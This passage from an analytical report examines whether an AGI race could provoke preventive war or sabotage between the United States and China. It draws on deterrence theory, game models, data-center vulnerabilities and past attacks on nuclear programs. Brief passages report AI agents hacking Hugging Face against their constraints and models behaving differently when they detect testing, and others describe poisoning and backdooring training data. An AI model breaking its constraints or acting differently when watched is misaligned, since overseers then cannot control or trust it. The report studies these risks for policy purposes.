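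He admits he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but he doubts that nuclear vulnerability would then be among their five biggest problems. He compares debating such an AGI to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. If an AGI could do anything physics permits, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to build it wouldn't make sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

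Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle with some tasks. It couldn't predict which route a general will choose if he decides by flipping a coin in private. Nor could it predict exactly how a complex war would unfold, because it would need too much information. An attacker trying to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power would need an enormous number of things to go right the first time, without being able to rehearse the whole operation under realistic conditions. Fearon broadly agrees with Edward Geist, who reached a similar conclusion in a 2023 book on AI and nuclear war.

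Suppose a state has 200 nuclear weapons in separate places, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, two weapons survive on average, and the attacker destroys all 200 only about 13 percent of the time. For a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 percent per weapon. This calculation would not apply if the attacker found a single fault, such as a flaw in the command system, that disabled the whole arsenal. Much of the dispute therefore concerns whether defenders can prevent such shared weaknesses.

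In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale is less confident that a state could defend against a counterforce strike (an attack on its nuclear weapons) by a rival with much better AI. He grants that the threatened state could expand its arsenal, keep its forces on higher alert, form alliances or negotiate arms treaties. But he thinks the rival could answer each countermeasure faster than the threatened state could come up with a new one. He estimates that the rival might be able to disarm the threatened state two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead.

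Even if this estimate is right, two to five years is long enough for the weaker state to notice what is happening. It could use the time to make its weapons harder to destroy, or attack while they still worked. Delaney similarly thinks an AI takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A large algorithmic breakthrough could surprise China, though Delaney thinks this would depart from the fairly steady progress so far.

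Fearon accepts that AGI might weaken second-strike capability under present arrangements. He expects that states would then build up their forces to restore it, which he considers costly and potentially dangerous in itself. Rendall and colleagues describe one such danger, which is that a weaker state that is losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Automation might make the state's deterrent harder to disable, but a technical error could then have terrible consequences.

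If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons remove much of the motive for preventive war described in his earlier work. In the two-round game, an attack was worth 1.13 to the declining state, while waiting could bring at most 1.00 if its chance of winning a later war fell to 10 percent. If its nuclear weapons guarantee it at least 15 percent of the second-round benefit, because the stronger state won't risk its own cities for that share, waiting can bring up to 1 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 1.14, slightly more than attacking. A guarantee of 30 percent raises the value of waiting to 1.27.

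However, a nuclear arsenal may not protect everything a state cares about. Fearon says that a nuclear-armed state without AGI could resist coercion over vital interests. On lesser issues, such as trade terms or control of a disputed reef, a threat of nuclear war would be much less believable, because such a war would usually be hard to justify. A state that falls behind in AI could therefore expect many small defeats even if it never faced an invasion.

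Leaders also have to believe that their weapons will still work. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the 2025 collection, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Brundage warns that a government might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent, even if its information was incomplete. Rendall and colleagues add that unjustified fears of this kind could make states quick to strike in a crisis. Fearon's argument lowers the risk of war only to the extent that officials in Beijing, Washington and other capitals accept it.

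Rendall and colleagues question whether people can judge if a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, comparing such speculation to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a reason to doubt confident predictions on either side. But governments have to decide using what they know, and the comparison gives them no particular reason to think that an attack would succeed.

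### Would faster progress be safer?

Burdette and Demelash associate rapid change with a higher risk of attack, but the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 collection that faster progress could make relations between states more stable. She thinks the main danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do and how they would react to pressure. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The longer similar uncertainty over AI lasts, the more chances there are for a serious miscalculation.

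Kreps's argument depends on governments and companies being able to follow one another's progress through published evaluations, disclosures about models and the size of computing sites, even if the code stays secret. She suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and looking for telltale patterns of energy use. Faster progress in secret would leave the parties just as uncertain and give them less time to find out the truth.

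Kreps also expects AGI to help prevent wars. An American president could use it to estimate how sanctions would affect the world economy, how a blockade would change politics in the target country, or how likely a conflict between allies was to spread. If rivals ran simulations under shared rules, their forecasts might converge. Each side would then better understand what the other feared and where a crisis was heading. She acknowledges that such systems could make errors or strengthen existing misperceptions, especially if officials treated their output as neutral truth.

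Her argument is strongest for wars that start by mistake, but a commitment problem can cause war even between states that agree on the facts. Suppose American and Chinese simulations both showed that the United States could dictate terms to China within a year. China would have better information, but it might also have a stronger reason to attack. Shared forecasts would reduce the danger only if they showed that the shift would be smaller than China feared, or that an attack would fail.

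Faster progress could shorten the period in which nobody knows when AGI will arrive, which is the effect Kreps concentrates on. But it might also make the shift in power more abrupt once AGI arrived, leaving the rising state less time to compensate its rival with gradual concessions. Burdette and Demelash warn about this second effect.

Brundage thinks the AI race is already moving dangerously fast. The superpowers reached a somewhat stable balance in the Cold War only after years of diplomacy, talks between their armed forces and work on ideas such as mutually assured destruction. With AI, he argues, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, so leaders might believe they were about to pass a point of no return and attack before they had reliable information.

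The two also disagree about how much time is left. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, although systems with some of its properties might come sooner. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage's timing is roughly right, the ambiguous period is nearly over, and speeding up the race further could shorten it only a little. If Kreps's assumption is right, a slower race could leave states guessing for decades, but it would also give them decades to negotiate.

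Kreps recognizes that a state may put itself at a disadvantage by revealing its progress if its rival keeps quiet, and that China might calculate that secrecy would give it an edge. She therefore proposes small, verifiable steps toward transparency. These may be easier to agree on than full disclosure, but they would not remove the most worrying uncertainty if the decisive breakthrough came from a new algorithm that used no additional chips.

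### Taiwan and crises with other causes

A government that would never start a war over AI alone might accept a higher risk of war in a dispute it already cared about, such as the one over Taiwan. China claims the island, the United States has long supported it, and its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. The chip designer Nvidia, for instance, relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

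If Chinese leaders expected American AI to make a later campaign for Taiwan hopeless, they would have a reason to act sooner. A blockade or invasion could also slow American AI by disrupting chip production on the island, which would make either option more attractive. The United States would have more reason to defend Taiwan if losing the chip factories meant losing its lead in AI. Both governments would face these incentives if they believed AI would matter a great deal for military power, even if they didn't believe in superintelligence.

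China also depends on the world economy that such a war would disrupt, and its leaders have lived with an unfavorable situation in Taiwan for decades. The AI race is therefore one of many considerations. It would matter most if Chinese leaders were already close to a decision and AI changed their view of whether waiting would help them.

Any crisis would be harder to manage if the two governments misjudged each other's strength. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is more difficult to count than planes or missiles, and that existing tests of AI systems are imprecise and often misleading. A hidden cyberattack could worsen the misjudgment. For example, American commanders might enter a confrontation without knowing that Chinese hackers had already compromised their networks, and both sides could then believe they had a good chance of winning.

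AI might also make crises safer. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help governments monitor arms agreements, make binding commitments and avoid some human errors of judgment. Rapid economic growth might reduce conflicts over scarce resources. But many of these benefits depend on AGI being available and trusted, and the pressure to attack could build before it arrives.

### Racing and sabotage as games

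Game theorists can show how states might end up racing or sabotaging each other even if both would prefer not to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but when both do, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies this standard game to AGI.

In a simple model of the race, with illustrative symbols and numbers, two states can each race or hold back. The first to build AGI gets a benefit worth A, and the other gets a smaller benefit, B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one races, the state that holds back has a lower chance of winning, x. Racing has a downside worth c, which includes the added risk of accidents.

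If the rival races, a state can expect 0.5A + 0.5B − c from racing too. By holding back it can expect xA + (1 − x)B. Racing is better when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The same condition applies if the rival holds back. Racing then brings (1 − x)A + xB − c and holding back brings 0.5A + 0.5B, so the difference is the same expression. A state that meets the condition will therefore race whatever it expects its rival to do.

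If A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.2 and c is 10, the left-hand side is 0.3 × 80 = 24, well above the cost of racing.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 60 | 36 |
| **State races** | 74 | 50 |

The figures are what the state can expect from each combination of choices. Both states race and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had held back.

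The result depends heavily on what leaders believe about AGI. If the loser would still get 70, because the technology spreads and the winner shares the benefits, the left-hand side falls to 9 and both states hold back. They also hold back if a state that does so can still win 40 percent of the time, for instance by copying its rival's methods, because the left-hand side is then 8. Belief in a decisive and lasting advantage makes A − B large and x small, so it encourages racing for much the same reasons that it encourages preventive attack.

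This game leaves out sabotage, but its payoffs can be used to estimate what an attack would be worth. Suppose one state has fallen behind and has only a 20 percent chance of winning. An attack that restored even odds would be worth (0.5 − 0.2)(100 − 20), which is again 24. If the attack had only a 30 percent chance of succeeding, it would be worth about 7. The state would attack only if this value exceeded the losses it expected from retaliation and other consequences.

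*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game in which cooperation would give the highest growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning that neither state can do better by changing its own choice alone. Some invented numbers illustrate how this can happen. Two states each get 3 if neither sabotages the other, and 1 if both do. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each state is therefore better off sabotaging whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival sabotages.

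Root then extends his model to include risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. He finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. In the invented example, suppose any sabotage makes it harder for the two states to agree on safety, and the resulting danger lowers each state's payoff by 2. A state that sabotages a restrained rival now gets only 2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. But a state that expects sabotage still does better by sabotaging too, since it gets −1 instead of −2. Cooperation is now possible, but only if each state trusts the other to cooperate.

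Even a government that did not worry about American domination might attack because it feared that an American company would build an AI nobody could control. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems sometimes knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them. A rival that took such incidents seriously could propose joint safety measures or try to shut the American program down.

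These games help show which beliefs matter, but they don't show the real payoffs. They also treat sabotage as a single choice with known consequences. Real leaders could choose an attack too minor to provoke much retaliation, or one so damaging that it led to war.

### What leaders would need to see

Rendall and colleagues think states would be especially likely to risk war if they could see that a rival's leading AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion. The most important evidence would come from inside AI companies, where AI already helps with research. Rendall and colleagues argue that the crucial role AI coding agents now play in AI engineering may show the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle.

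But AI can help with engineering without causing an intelligence explosion. An agent may write most of the code for an experiment while people still choose the question, judge the result and wait for a large computer to become available. An intelligence explosion would require each improvement in AI to speed up the next by enough to overcome these delays. A rival government would therefore learn more from whether the pace of improvement in a company's models was increasing than from how much of the company's code AI wrote.

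Researchers disagree about how fast technology would advance once AI could do most human work. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of that point. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who study the consequences of advanced AI, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. Skeptics, including Fearon, reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement, production and adoption. Given those delays, a military planner might see a rival's AI program as a threat that can wait.

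Tests of AI systems offer limited help because they are imprecise and can mislead. Advanced models can often detect that they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. A foreign intelligence service might also see a company buying more chips and hiring fewer researchers without knowing whether AI had taken over the research or the company had changed its plans.

The openness Kreps argues for would calm Chinese leaders if published results showed that American AI was improving more slowly than they feared. Her case would be hardest to defend if the results showed an intelligence explosion under way, because the United States would then be giving Chinese leaders the evidence that Rendall and colleagues think could make them willing to risk a nuclear war.

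## The means of attack and how much delay each could buy

Most of the means available to a government that wants to stop a rival's AI program would only slow it down. A six-month delay, which Delaney uses as his threshold, could matter a great deal to a state that expects to catch up in that time, but very little to one that will be just as far behind when the delay ends.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the means of attack as an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centers or their power supply. The top rung is wider hostilities, which may not involve AI sites. Attacks lower on the ladder are easier to deny and usually do less damage.

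### Large targets in known places

Companies concentrate their chips in very large sites because the chips in a training run must exchange data constantly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing as of November 2026. Colossus 2 follows with about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

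Sites of this size are almost impossible to hide. Epoch AI, a research organization, finds and measures them using satellite images, permits and company announcements, which foreign intelligence services can study too. The sites are also hard to replace. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) explains that the densest racks of AI chips need liquid cooling, and that older data centers can't run them without rebuilding. A company that lost its main site therefore couldn't just move its work to an ordinary data center.

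An attacker would still have to work out which sites matter. About 80 percent of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's real capacity could easily be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts. An attacker also can't tell from power capacity what the chips are doing, since one site may serve many customers or run several projects at once. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find, and together they may have a lot of computing power.

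The rest of an AI program isn't tied to one location. Companies can copy model weights and code to other places, and researchers remember which methods worked. A company that loses a half-trained model can therefore start again without repeating many of the failed experiments that preceded it.

### From espionage to covert sabotage

Espionage leaves the rival's program intact, and the victim may never notice it. It can also show a government where to attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt, as Brundage does, that American companies could keep a capable state from stealing their models. One reader commented that stealing a model's weights is arguably itself an attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. A shortage of chips might still limit what China gained from a stolen model, and the United States could go on to train a better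 one.

An attacker could covertly sabotage a rival's AI program by using insiders to tamper with a model or suppliers to deliver compromised equipment. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes AI data centers as likely targets for Chinese and Russian sabotage and theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) finds that security at leading AI companies is far below what they would need against a determined state, and warns that Chinese components could bring "trojan horses" into data centers. An attacker could also poison a model's training data by planting harmful material in it. Research cited by Help Net Security found that the number of poisoned samples needed stays nearly constant however large the training set is, so a company can't protect itself just by collecting more data.

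Even successful sabotage may delay the victim only briefly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training. They would probably notice serious damage, which is easier to spot, long before training ended, and could return to an earlier saved version. For instance, if a company saves a copy every day and sabotage goes unnoticed for 20 days, it loses about 20 days of training plus the time it takes to find the cause, but it loses almost nothing if its engineers notice on the first day.

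A backdoor could be harder to find because the model would behave normally until the attacker triggered it. Delaney suggests that China could stop the United States from trusting its own models in sensitive uses by inserting malicious code into American training runs, or merely by claiming to have done so. A company might finish its model on time, but the armed forces might then spend months checking it. A false claim could cause the same delay for a while, though officials would probably take it less seriously each time China repeated it.

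### Open cyberattacks

In an open cyberattack, the attacker accepts that the victim will notice. The attack may damage data center equipment or interrupt the electricity and cooling that the chips need. The victim may still struggle to prove who caused the outage. If the attack only shuts systems down, operators may restore them within days. Physical damage could take much longer to repair, especially if replacement equipment is scarce.

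A malware attack is unlikely to reach every important machine. MIRI notes that AI hardware may differ from site to site and belong to different organizations, and that operators could switch off the power if malware started spreading. Even Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

An attacker could try again, but the victim would by then have repaired the weakness and tightened security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the viability of repeated sabotage as an open research question. The only direct experience comes from tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis. In the exercises MIRI's essay describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. Its author had not yet seen even unrestricted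 cyberattacks or military strikes halt AI development in a game. Such games reflect their designers' and players' assumptions, so they are weak evidence about what a real campaign would achieve.

### Strikes on data centers, power and chip supply

A missile can destroy chips that a cyberattack would only switch off. The victim would know at once that it was under attack, and people working at the site could die. If the attacker hit power stations or the grid instead, homes and hospitals might lose electricity too.

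Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, which is a rough guide to how long rebuilding would take. Rebuilding could be faster if the foundations and grid connection survived, or slower if chips were hard to get. But a country can recover without rebuilding the site if others are already under construction.

How quickly a country recovers from a strike depends on how fast it is adding computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Suppose a country's total capacity grew at that rate and a strike destroyed 90 percent of it. If new sites still opened on schedule, the country would regain its former capacity in about six and a half months. After 21 months, it would be only about five weeks behind where it would have been without the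 attack. If its capacity doubled every twelve months instead, it would take about eleven months to regain its former capacity.

These figures are optimistic for the victim, because investors might refuse to pay for new data centers that could be bombed, and the attacker might strike new ones as they opened. But a government could also take over the surviving chips and give them to its best AI company. If that company had used a fifth of the country's chips before the attack, and the attack destroyed half of the country's total, the company could end up with two and a half times as many as before. The chips might be too scattered for one large training run, but the company could still use them for experiments.

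An attack on the supply of new chips could cause a longer delay than one on existing data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that powerful states could block the fragile supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. Chips already in use would keep running, so the delay would depend on how many more the rival needed to build the model that the attacker feared. If it already had enough, a blockade would cause little delay.

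Of the individual kinds of attack Delaney considers, high-altitude nuclear detonations would cause the longest delay, probably years. Most of the harm would fall on people with no connection to AI.

### Wider hostilities

At the highest level of escalation, an attacker could blockade ports, threaten important industries or attack the rival's armed forces. These actions would be highly visible, and they might leave the data centers, the model weights and the people who made them unharmed. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, for example, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI or stealing their best models.

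The effect on AI would be hard to predict. A long war could divert electricity, money and engineers from training, but it could also persuade the rival to put far more of them into AI. Destroying enough of the rival's forces might delay the shift in military power for years without delaying the next model at all, since the rival would still be developing better AI while it rebuilt.

### Before, during and after training

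Destroying a data center can delay a rival's AI model most when the company developing it still needs the site's computing power for training. If the strike comes before the training run begins, the company has to find other chips or wait. After a strike during the run, it can resume from a saved copy if one is stored elsewhere, but it still needs another suitable site.

Once training ends, the company can send copies of the finished weights to other sites within hours. An attacker that wants to eliminate the model must then find and destroy every copy. If there are ten copies in separate places and the attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each, it has only about a 35 percent chance of destroying them all.

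An attack on a rival's chips after training could still reduce how much work the model does. If a company had enough chips to run 100,000 copies of an AI researcher and lost 90 percent of those chips, it could run only 10,000 copies. Research would slow down, probably by less than a factor of ten because the remaining copies could work on the most promising ideas. An attacker that feared an intelligence explosion might therefore gain some time even after the breakthrough model existed.

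An attacker that waits gets better evidence about the rival's program but a worse opportunity to stop it. Months before training, the attacker may have little more than construction plans and optimistic statements from company executives. By the time tests show that the model can automate research, copies of the weights may already be stored in several places.

### Could a country protect its data centers?

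Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that burying data centers isn't practical. They estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build and that burial would cost several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and Khoja add that data centers are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. Protecting them against other kinds of attack as well would take time and money away from AI research.

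The delay looks like the more serious obstacle. If an ordinary site takes close to two years to build, one that took three to five times as long would need roughly six to ten. Even two extra years would be a severe handicap, because the record for computing capacity at one site is doubling every seven months. In those two years, a competitor building without protection could complete a site about ten times as powerful.

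Burying computing clusters would be expensive, but the cost is no longer out of proportion to what the industry spends. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2026, expected America's biggest technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters that year. A government that thought national survival was at stake could probably find several hundred billion dollars over several years. It might not need to bury everything. It could keep copies of its model weights, which take up very little space, in a secure vault and protect one site for its most important research.

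Cheaper protection for sites above ground also has limits. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) mentions reinforced construction, drone jamming and air defenses, but warns that these are costly and may not stop sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the surrounding power supply.

Spreading a training run over several sites usually makes it less efficient, because distant chips exchange data more slowly than chips in the same building. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better algorithms, hardware and distributed computing methods will at some point make big data centers unnecessary for further progress. Wildeford and Delaney likewise argue that training is becoming less dependent on particular places. These are forecasts, and the sites in Epoch AI's ranking show that companies still find it worthwhile to concentrate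 their chips in one place.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are therefore probably right that the United States and China couldn't protect their largest sites against missiles within the next few years. Their claim is much weaker for finished models, and given a decade, a government could build underground or disperse its chips. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a rival that still wanted to stop them would have only missiles left.

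### Data centers on foreign soil

An attacker can damage American AI without striking American territory if the data centers are abroad. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build advanced AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In March 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon facilities in the Gulf. Help Net Security observes that cheap drones can reach expensive buildings full of sensitive hardware in the region. Most countries would find it far harder to reach a data center in Indiana.

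An attacker might expect a weaker response to a strike in the Gulf than to one on the American mainland. But the host state might respond itself or ask the United States to. Brookings warns that the United States might take on new security commitments to defend training clusters if they became concentrated abroad. An attack on a company's building could then bring an ally's armed forces into the conflict.

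The host government can also cause trouble without using force. Brookings notes that local law may allow it to demand data or make a company change its operations, and that dependence on foreign sites would give it leverage in a diplomatic dispute. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that an adversary could rent space in a data center shared by several companies and try to reach a neighbor's equipment. American regulators have no jurisdiction overseas to set security standards that would make this harder.

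The delay from losing a foreign site would depend on what the company used it for. According to Brookings, companies have good reason to put the chips that answer users' requests near those users, but they can train models almost anywhere. Destroying a site that only served customers in the Gulf might disrupt business there without delaying the next American model. If the company trained its best model at that site, losing it could matter as much as losing a site in Indiana or Texas. The three largest operating sites in Epoch AI's ranking are in the United States, so for now an attacker would have to strike American soil to hit the most valuable targets.

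### Comparing the means

A dagger (†) marks a rough judgment based on the evidence for each kind of attack. No state has tried to stop a rival's most advanced AI project by force, so even the unmarked delays are researchers' estimates.

| Means | Expected delay to the rival's AI | Visibility | Collateral harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage and theft of weights | None, but may narrow the gap† | Low unless discovered† | Little† |
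| Covert sabotage of training | Days to a few months† | Low at first, higher once performance suffers† | Little† |
| Open cyberattack on a site or its power | Days to several months† | High, though the attacker may deny responsibility† | Slight if confined to the site, serious if the public grid fails† |
| Strikes on the largest data centers | Several months to two years† | Very high† | Deaths at the site and possible power cuts† |
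| Blocking the supply of AI chips | Months or years (Hendrycks and Khoja) | High if by blockade or strike† | Severe economic losses in many countries† |
| High-altitude nuclear detonations | Years (Delaney) | Unmistakable† | Catastrophic† |
| Attacks on armed forces or other non-AI targets | Anywhere from none to years† | Very high† | Potentially catastrophic† |

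## What past arms races and attacks on rival programs led to

Most of the evidence about the possible results of attacking an AI program comes from the history of other weapons. Political scientists have counted how often arms races ended in war, and a smaller literature covers attacks on nuclear programs. The nuclear cases are the closer match because a reactor, like a data center, can serve civilian or military purposes, and a rival can come to fear it years before it produces anything dangerous.

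### Do arms races end in war?

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 disputes between major powers. For each dispute, he estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing beforehand, smoothed out the yearly jumps, and multiplied the two rates. The product is high only if both sides were arming quickly at the same time. Of the 28 disputes that followed such a race, 23 escalated to war (82 percent), compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 percent).

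Critics objected that Wallace counted each pair of countries in a world war as a separate dispute. Germany's wars with Britain, France and Russia in 1914 would then count as three independent pieces of evidence linking arms races to war, even though all three came from a single crisis. Paul Diehl measured arming differently, combined overlapping disputes, and found a far weaker link between arms races and war.

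Susan Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by testing the different measures and sets of disputes against each other. Arming was associated with escalation in every combination, and leaving out the contested pairs of countries from the world wars barely changed the result. She also followed the rivals for longer and found that many of the disputes that both Wallace and Diehl had classified as arms races without escalation were between countries that fought each other within five years. If AI follows the same pattern, a peaceful end to one crisis between the United States and China would be weak evidence that the race was safe.

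Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that a correlation doesn't show whether arms races cause wars. Two states that expect to fight over Taiwan, for example, will both arm, and may then fight for reasons unrelated to the arming. Crescenzi and Diehl also wanted researchers to rely less on military spending as a measure. That would matter even more in an AI race, because companies do most of the investing and their data centers don't appear in defense budgets.

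*Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik* (Sample, 1998) suggests that leaders who see the world in terms of power politics interpret a dispute differently when both sides are arming. The paper examines buildups alongside other possible influences, including disputed territory, the burden of defense spending, the balance of power and nuclear weapons.

The older figures are probably a poor guide to the United States and China because both countries have nuclear weapons. Most of the disputes Wallace studied took place before such weapons existed. Afterwards, the United States and the Soviet Union competed for four decades in the largest nuclear arms race without fighting a major direct war. China and the Soviet Union clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kashmir in 1999, but neither conflict became a full-scale war. There have been very few pairs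 of nuclear-armed rivals, so it is hard to estimate how rare a full-scale war between them is.

A nuclear arsenal gives less protection against states without nuclear weapons. *Additional Cases*, an appendix by the political scientist Paul Avey, counts sixteen wars in which only one side had nuclear weapons. They include Egypt and Syria's attack on Israeli forces in 1973 and Argentina's war with Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982. In most of them, the fighting stayed far from the nuclear power's cities.

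Benmelech and Monteiro find that even sharp increases in military spending deter attacks only modestly. Nioutsikos thinks the debate over arms races and war has reached a stalemate. On the present evidence, an arms race is a useful warning sign of war, but it is unclear how much the race itself adds to the danger.

### Who attacks nuclear programs

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Its statistical analysis suggests that states were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic, or when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged.

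In 2020 other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of earlier violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. An estimate almost three times its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance. But rerunning the code doesn't test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases correctly.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found little evidence that expected retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. They conclude that a government that feels sufficiently threatened by a rival's future bomb will accept serious consequences to prevent it.

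States have rarely attacked a rival's nuclear program. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey that runs to about 2012, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on the nuclear facilities of states without nuclear weapons, all aimed at Nazi Germany, Iraq, Iran or Syria. Most took place during wars that had started for other reasons. Only Israel launched surprise raids in peacetime, in 1981 and 2007. Fuhrmann also describes at least nine pairs of states in which one seriously considered attacking the other's program but held back.

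The wartime attacks give some idea of how hard it is to stop a program by force. In 1942 British commandos failed to destroy a plant in German-occupied Norway that produced heavy water, which Germany wanted for its nuclear research. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it and set production back by a few months. When Germany tried to ship the heavy water out in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft heavily damaged some Iraqi nuclear plants, but many bombs missed. Other facilities escaped damage because American planners didn't know they existed or where they were.

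Fuhrmann and Kreps's three conditions suggest that an American attack on China's AI program would fit the historical pattern better than a Chinese attack on America's. Two of the conditions apply equally to both countries, since their interests diverge and they fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, though that was decades ago. The third condition, that the target is an autocracy, applies only to China. However, Chinese leaders may not find American democracy reassuring, and the states that attacked nuclear programs in the past were mostly democracies or their enemies in the Middle East. The pattern may therefore have more to do with Israel, Iraq and Iran than with autocracies in general.

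### Attacks that leaders rejected

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. During those years, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy and be ready to go to war if it refused. He thought such a war would be terrible, but less terrible than one fought after the Soviets had their own bomb.

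American leaders never adopted the idea of a preventive attack. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the nuclear war that Russell feared has not happened. This is the clearest historical test of the claim that a state with a monopoly has a strong motive to attack, and the United States let its rival catch up. But it could not have destroyed the Soviet program without heavy losses, and a country with an AI monopoly might think it could destroy a rival's program without them.

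China's nuclear program was the next serious case. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and his options included tactical nuclear strikes and sending Taiwanese saboteurs. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the planning from declassified records in an article on whether to "strangle the baby in the cradle". In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

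Officials in Washington also began to doubt that the danger justified an attack. A State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to make an attack worth the risks. Bombing might miss important sites, and China could rebuild within a few years. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China held its first test the next month, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

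The American decision is what theories of preventive war would predict for a state that expects only a small shift in power. But such expectations can change a great deal. Kennedy saw the program as an intolerable threat, while many of the officials who studied it thought it was manageable. American or Chinese leaders could likewise come to see a rival's AI as more or less threatening than they first thought.

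In 1969 the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities during fighting on their border. China had been a nuclear power for about five years but had few means of delivering its weapons to distant targets. A Soviet official in Washington asked an American counterpart how the United States would react to a strike. The American response was discouraging, the Soviet Union and China opened talks that autumn, and no attack followed. No nuclear power is known to have come closer to openly attacking another's nuclear program.

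Several other governments made plans or looked for partners. Fuhrmann describes these cases, among others:

| Possible attack | When | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt on Israel's nuclear site at Dimona | 1967 | Israel destroyed Egypt's air force first |
| Soviet Union on South Africa | 1970s | Washington declined to help |
| Libya on Dimona | 1981 | Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest in helping |
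| India on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta | 1982–1987 | Indira Gandhi approved a strike, but India called it off |
| Pakistan on Indian nuclear sites | 1984 | Pakistan did not attack |
| United States on North Korea | 1994 | The two governments reached a temporary deal |

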